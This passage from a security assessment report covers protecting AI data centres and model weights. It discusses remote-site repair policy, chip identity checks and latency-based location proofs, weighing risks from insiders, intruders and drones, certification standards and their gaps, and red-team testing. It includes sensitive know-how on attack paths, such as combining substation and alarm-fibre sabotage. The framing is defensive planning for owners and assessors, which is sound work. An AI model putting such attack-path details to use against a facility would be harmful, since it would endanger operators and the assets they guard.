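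A compromise is to let failures accumulate and repair them every three months. About 125 servers would be awaiting repair by the end of each quarter and about 63 on average, or 0.6% of the site. Those idle machines would be worth about $25 million, but the enclosures would be open on a few planned days a year instead of almost every day.

| Policy | What a remote site changes |
|---|---|
| Escorted repair | A small crew has fewer people to act as escorts, and a specialist may need days to arrive |
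| Swapping sealed units | The owner needs more spares and has longer journeys to protect, unless it builds a workshop inside the fence |
| Leaving failures in place | Nobody has to travel, but the extra servers cost as much as they would in a city |
| Quarterly repair | One vetted crew can visit for a few days, with extra escorts for that period |

Site B's owner would probably do best to swap sealed units in the weight enclave every quarter and repair everything else as it fails. But crews who find 125 faults waiting will be in a hurry, and rushed people skip checks, so each visit needs a spare day or two.

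### Counting chips and watching the gate

A related problem is how to show that chips remain where their owner declared them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two approaches. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which is possible with today's technology. Or the chips could report their own location, which would probably need better protection against tampering.

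Counting is more reliable when each chip has an identifier that nobody can copy. Thiergart and colleagues want manufacturers to embed an identity key in the hardware of each accelerator. An inspector could send each chip a random number and check the signature on the reply. A dummy server with a real machine's serial-number sticker, as in the Supermicro smuggling case, would fail this test. The test works only if the keys stay secret. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of a chip's private key as the main security problem for location reports, because the thief could fake the chip's location.

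Location reports rely on the time a chip takes to answer a trusted server at a known place. The greatest distance the chip can be from that server is:

d = v × t / 2

where t is the time for the round trip and v is the speed of the signal, about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A reply after 2 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 200 kilometres. Delays can make a chip look farther away than it is but never nearer, so the method can show that a chip is in the right region and not that it is in the right building. A remote site far from any trusted server gets a looser result. At an air-gapped site the outside servers cannot reach the chips at all, so the inspectors would have to place their own server inside the fence and guard it.

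An operator can run an identity check on every chip each night and learn of a missing one within a day. At any given time, some chips won't respond because they have failed, and a thief could report a stolen chip as broken. The operator therefore has to match each unresponsive chip to a part on the repair bench or a destruction record.

Inspectors have less time, so they would check a sample, which has the same limits as sampling a delivery of new servers. By counting chips, they can therefore detect a country moving chips to a secret data centre, but they would rarely detect a single theft, and an altered chip that still signs correctly would pass.

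**Portal monitoring** checks everything that passes through a site's exits. Arms inspectors used it at missile factories during and after the Cold War. At a data centre, they could scan each outgoing vehicle and compare its load with the declared list. This intrudes less than a count because inspectors never need to enter the data hall, but it works only if guards or cameras cover every other way out. It would suit Site B, which has a single gate and a few truckloads of failed servers a month, better than a city site with several tenants and deliveries all day. The same checkpoint would also catch stolen accelerators for the owner, though a small storage drive is much harder to find in a lorry than a server is.

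Knowing where chips are does not show how they are being used, so Scher and Thiergart also describe compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of the work its chips have done, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then argues that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. At a large site, the unverified share has to be very small. If 80,000 chips run all year and inspectors verify 95% of their time, about 35 million chip-hours remain unverified, which is more than the 21.6 million needed to run 10,000 chips for 90 days.

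## Combining the findings into one judgement

The assessor now has findings about attackers, barriers, staff, deliveries and supplies, but the owner wants a single answer, such as whether the model weights can move to site B next month. To reach one, the assessor rates each threat, looks for the path an attacker would prefer, and asks the owner to accept the remaining risk in writing.

### Two ratings for each threat

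Since nobody has a good estimate of how likely an attack is, the assessor gives each threat one rating for its consequence and another for the evidence that the protection works.

Consequences are easiest to compare in units that anyone can check, such as hours. Russia's digital ministry uses hours in its recommendations for protecting data centres from drones, according to Kommersant. The top category is for sites whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more. The middle category covers important regional or industry systems, with a threshold of four hours, and the lowest covers other corporate sites. By that measure, a top-category service does not belong at site B, because if engineers need 45 minutes to get there, almost any fault that requires a visit will last an hour.

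Hours are a poor measure of loss when model weights are stolen, because that loss is permanent. Three grades of consequence are probably enough: losses the owner can repair in days, losses that take months to repair, and permanent losses. The evidence needs a separate scale.

| Evidence | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Tested | Independent people tried the attack or timed the whole response, and the protection held |
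| Calculated | Someone worked out the result from inputs measured at this site |
| Documented | A plan, contract or certificate describes the protection, but nobody has measured it |
| Absent | There is no protection, or it failed its last test |

Before seeing any results, the owner should decide how much evidence each grade of consequence requires. A reasonable rule would require a test for permanent losses, a calculation for losses lasting months, and only documents for losses lasting days. If the evidence falls short, the owner can improve the protection, keep the asset elsewhere or accept the risk in writing. Nobody can test a missile strike, so the owner should assume the site would lose the hall and concentrate on limiting the damage.

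### Why an average hides a fatal weakness

Suppose two sites each face six kinds of attack. One site stops five of them 95% of the time and the sixth only 2% of the time. The other stops each of the six 75% of the time. The lopsided site has the higher average, 79.5% against 75%, but an attacker who knows about the gap will use it and succeed 98% of the time, compared with 25% at the even site.

Weighting the scores does not remove the problem, because any average lets strength in one place make up for weakness in another. That is reasonable for storms and equipment faults, which don't look for gaps, and the owner can simply add up their expected losses. For each attacker who can choose, the owner should look for the largest value of:

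(1 − PEᵢ) × Cᵢ

Conditional risk is calculated separately for each path i. Suppose a criminal group at site B could try to seize $10 million of chips, with a 98% chance of success, or copy weights worth $500 million, with a 5% chance. The expected losses are $9.8 million and $25 million. Copying the weights therefore deserves attention first, if the group could find a buyer for them.

The most serious attack may combine several weaknesses that looked tolerable separately. The facilities team may report that the cameras have no backup power, the power company that the substation has a weak fence, and the network team that all alarm signals leave on one fibre. If each team rates its own finding as minor, nobody notices that two easy acts of sabotage, at the substation and on the fibre, would disable the cameras and stop alarms from leaving the site. The assessor should therefore bring the teams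 together and ask them to plan an attack using one another's findings.

### Writing down what is accepted

An accepted risk needs a short written entry that names the attack and the likely loss, explains why the owner has chosen not to prevent the attack, and gives a date or event that will reopen the decision. An entry for site B might record that an arsonist could stop the servers for six weeks, that a reserve cluster costs more than the company would lose in that time, and that the decision lapses if the site starts hosting a hospital system.

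The person who signs to accept a risk should control the budget and be accountable for any loss. A site security manager who signs because headquarters refused the money has not accepted the risk on the owner's behalf. Customers may also need to know about the entry, since a company that rents racks at site B may have planned for an outage of only two days.

### Sites A, B and C compared

The sites still have the same building, chips and weights. The table assumes that site A relies on more contractors and gives 60 people unescorted access, that site B gives it to 30, and that site C adds 21 guards. The chance that any one person is compromised is still the invented 0.5%. The intruder figures are for an attacker who wants to wreck the hall.

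| Threat | Site A (city) | Site B (remote, no armed guards) | Site C (remote, own force) | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders | Responders arrive in time in 30% of attacks | 1% | 62% | Outage |
| Air attack | No defence; fire crew in about 12 minutes | No defence; fire crew in about 45 minutes | Same as site B | Outage |
| Insiders | 26% chance of at least one | 14% | 23% | Theft of weights |
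| Supply chain | Short delivery route, few spares | Two-day route, many spares | Same as site B | Both |
| Tampering and emanations | A stranger could rent the office next door | Wide controlled land, few people to escort repairs | Same land, with guards to move a parked van | Theft of weights |
| Loss of supplies | Several roads and suppliers nearby | One road, long wait for repairs | Same as site B | Outage |

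Site B is the worst choice for an owner who most fears an outage. The choice between A and C depends on how long repairs take. If the responders always win when they arrive in time, saboteurs succeed in 70% of attacks at site A and 38% at site C, so site C loses less time as long as its repairs take less than about 1.8 times as long as site A's. Site C is better when repairs have to wait for replacement chips, because distance then adds little to the delay, but site A might be better when the damage is a plumbing fault that takes an afternoon to fix. Site A would also do better in an air attack or a fuel shortage.

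An owner who most fears theft of the weights may rank site B first. If the drives are encrypted and an alarm at the hall door erases the keys held in the machines within seconds, burglars could take the hardware but not a usable model, even if the police arrived too late to stop them. The main remaining danger would then be insiders, and site B has the fewest people with access. A saboteur could trigger the erasure on purpose, but reloading the keys might take only an hour.

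This ranking depends on site B's erasure working. If nobody has tested it and it fails, intruders there would have the longest time alone with running machines, and site B would rank last. Site C could match site B on protection against insiders if its guards carried only emergency keys. Against a foreign intelligence service, headcount matters much less, and site A's neighbours may matter more.

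### What existing standards certify

The table covers the documents an owner is most likely to cite.

| Document | What it covers | What compliance shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, revision 5, updated August 2025 | A catalogue of controls, including physical ones | The organisation applied the controls it selected | Whether they would stop a particular attacker |
| ISO/IEC 22237 | Data centre facilities, including availability and protection | An assessor checked a design, building or company against it | Which of those the assessor checked |
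| ANSI/TIA-942 | Design, power, cooling, cabling, safety and physical security | A tier from 1 to 4, with 4 the most resilient | Insiders and equipment altered before delivery |
| ICD 705 | Rooms for secret intelligence | A government official approved the room | Cooling and power outside the room |
| UK guidance from NPSA and techUK | Advice to owners on threats and protection | Nothing, since nobody issues a certificate | How the owner would prove that it followed the advice |

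This report's description of the TIA tiers follows Lee (2025), *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*. A site can earn its tier through spare generators and good cabling even if its cleaners are easy to bribe. TIA, the trade body behind the standard, concedes in *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards* that no single standard covers every scenario.

A certificate may also cover a company rather than a building. In January 2026 the British certifier BSI announced an award under ISO/IEC 22237-1 to BK Gulf, an engineering contractor. BK Gulf's manager said the award reflected the firm's ability to deliver compliant data centres and was not for a single project. Such an award is useful to someone hiring a builder, but a customer renting racks should ask whether anyone assessed the hall that contains them.

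None of this helps much against drones. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker that most of the industry's security standards focus on restricting physical access.

### The gap analysis of February 2026 and what followed

The Foundation for American Innovation judged the common standards against one case, a training data centre with a single owner and a single tenant. It found them effective for the environments they were written for. The gaps it identified include the following:

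- No standard defines model weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data, or gives common names to incidents such as a poisoned training run.
- Most traffic in a training cluster moves between its own machines, at speeds that may defeat ordinary monitoring.
- Staff who suspect an intrusion have to weigh stopping the cluster against the cost of lost computing time.
- Few standards outside the classified world ask for enough protection against emanations.

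Operators treat an AI site like any other data centre or invent their own controls, and customers cannot easily compare two sites' claims. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's high-impact baseline, the controls selected for systems whose failure would do severe harm, and recording where AI hardware needs different controls.

NIST may start lower. It intends to draw on its high-performance computing guidance when it writes rules for AI data centres, and that guidance adapts 60 controls and builds on the moderate baseline. Its July 2026 AI draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative, so an owner could follow the draft fully and still have a physically insecure site.

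Two other bodies of work cover parts of the building. Quality Digest's *TIA Advances AI‑Ready Data Centers With ANSI/TIA‑942 Addendum* (2026) reports that TIA has announced an AI addendum to its data center standard. In September, NIST released a draft revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which includes building automation and physical access control among the systems to protect. This matters because a door controller is a computer, and anyone who takes it over can open the door without a badge.

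Legal duties in the United States mostly concern matters other than physical security. WilmerHale lists reviews of foreign investment, limits on foreign access to sensitive data, and export controls on chips. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* reported that regulators had finalised no supply-chain rule specific to data centres. The law requiring protection against physical damage at data centres built for federal use was due to expire in September, and Congress was not working on a replacement, according to Straight Arrow News' *Federal data center rules expire in September*. The seven data centre laws that California adopted that month deal with energy, water, environmental review and electricity rates, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Data Centers*.

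Russia has gone furthest towards a duty to protect facilities, with a penalty for failure. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a decree of August 2026 lets the government take temporary control of critical infrastructure whose operators fail to protect it adequately. Russian media say the new rules are also affecting data centres. The threat of seizure gives owners a strong reason to act, but a state that takes over a data hall still has to obtain the nets, screens and air defences.

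Market participants told Kommersant that the ministry's drone recommendations would raise providers' prices by about 10%. An investor replied that adding 5–10% to the cost of a site is trivial compared with losing 87% of its value. By his figures, the extra spending pays for itself if it has at least a 6–11% chance of preventing such a loss over the life of the site, not counting the months of downtime. The chance may well be that high near Moscow, but this is much less obvious in Siberia.

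### What tests add

A certificate records what an assessor saw on the day. A test shows what the site does when somebody tries to get in, though a few passes prove less than owners may think. If a site passes n independent tests in a row, the highest failure rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After two passes and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 78%. After ten passes it could be as high as 26%, and it takes 59 to bring that upper limit down to 5%. Staff can trigger a door sensor 59 times in a morning, but they can't stage 59 realistic raids. The owner should therefore test the parts often and the whole response occasionally, and treat one failed response as stronger evidence than several successful ones.

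Announced exercises are safer and good for teaching people their jobs, but they measure the guards at their best. Unannounced exercises give a more realistic measure of the response. Suppose site C's force takes 8 minutes to respond in announced drills and 11 minutes without warning. Its chance of interrupting the thieves falls from 0.84 to 0.66, and the owner should plan with the lower figure. Unannounced exercises are dangerous where guards carry guns, so one person in the control room must know about the exercise and be able to stop it. The owner also needs the local police chief's consent to include the police in an unannounced exercise.

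The NIST catalogue has an entry for testing physical access points. The organisation chooses how often to test and whether to give warning. The high-impact baseline does not include this entry, so an owner who adopts that baseline has to add it separately.

An independent red team, a group hired to behave like the attackers, should have the same means as the design basis threat, including a valid badge, and be free to choose its path. If the owner allows attempts only at the front gate, the findings will cover only the front gate. The team should be separate from the guard contractor and report to someone who doesn't manage the security budget. Given how often guards at Oak Ridge saw test material in advance, as few people as possible should know the test date.

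Some tests don't require a simulated break-in. WilmerHale advises owners to check whether the site can run safely without vendors or outside connections, and to run exercises that cover cyber, physical and grid emergencies. Police1 proposes a scenario in which police receive a credible threat to a facility that is also having an unexplained outage. A full shutdown test is expensive. At $2 per accelerator-hour, idling 80,000 accelerators for four hours would cost $640,000, so most owners would test one hall at a time.

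A failed test should change the rating the same day, even if the repair will take months. Until the repair is finished, the owner needs a stopgap, such as extra guards or moving the weights to another site. Testers should then repeat the attack and also try a different one, in case staff have fixed only the flaw that the first attack used. Punishing the guard who missed the intruder is usually a mistake, because it gives guards a reason to find out the date of the next test in advance.

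### Can a company certify itself?

In an appendix to the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether approval by the company's own security officer gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

The arrangement has practical advantages. The company knows its own site, can approve a hall without waiting for an outside official, and keeps the details of its defences to itself. Government approval doesn't guarantee that defences will work either, since the assessment at Y-12 gave the alarms high marks two months before the break-in.

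The obvious objection is that the officer would be judging an employer that wants the hall open. IAPS argues that private firms will probably underinvest in security because they do not bear the full cost of a breach, and the officer would work under the same incentives. Thiergart and colleagues do not settle how high the limit on outgoing data should be, or whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The officer could therefore choose how strict a requirement is and then decide that the site meets it.

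The value of a certificate depends on how often an unsound site would fail to get one. Suppose half of all sites are sound. If self-certifying companies approve every sound site and 80% of unsound ones, a certificate raises the chance that a site is sound from 50% to only 56%. If independent assessors approve 95% of sound sites and 20% of unsound ones, the chance rises to 83%. These rates are invented, but customers could learn something about real ones by asking how many sites an assessor has refused.

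Self-certification seems acceptable as a company's internal check but weak as assurance to outsiders. An outside accreditor with government clearance would be better, although companies might resist giving one access. A cheaper improvement is to require a second signature from someone the company cannot dismiss, such as an assessor appointed by its insurer, who would lose money by approving a bad site.

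### Evidence an outside reviewer should ask for

The right-hand column lists signs that a site is secure only on paper.

| Ask for | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| The threat model, with the reason for each choice | The listed attackers are exactly those the existing defences can stop |
| Written agreements with police and other responders | No arrival time, or officers who have never seen the site |
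| Three months of raw alarm logs, including dismissed alarms | Operators close alarms within seconds, or a sensor has been silent for weeks |
| Every timed response, announced and unannounced | Only averages, or an unbroken record of passes |
| Repair records for cameras, locks and backup power | Temporary fixes that are months old |
| People with unescorted access, matched to current staff and badge use | Leavers with working badges, or the same two people paired every night |
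| Delivery, seal and repair records | The supplier chose which machines to inspect, or nobody has ever reported a broken seal |
| A map of shared vendors, firmware, substations, fibre routes and water sources | Two supplies drawn as separate lines that nobody has traced on the ground |
| The last full restoration from backup, including the keys | Successful backups that nobody has ever restored |
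| The list of accepted risks | An empty list, or one signed by someone without a budget |
| Security incidents, including those the company did not report | Nothing to show after several years of operation |

Reviewers should pay particular attention to unreported incidents. IAPS notes that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. That judgement may have been right, but reviewers should see the reasoning behind it.

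The reviewer should choose the samples and trace a few of them from start to finish. For a dismissed alarm, that means finding the video, the operator's note, the record of the patrol that went to look, and the repair order if the sensor was faulty. A site that follows its procedures can usually produce all of these within about an hour, while one that doesn't will offer its written policy on dismissed alarms instead.

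Together, these records would show someone how to attack the facility, so the reviewer should read them on site, under the same rules as any other visitor, and take away only the conclusions.
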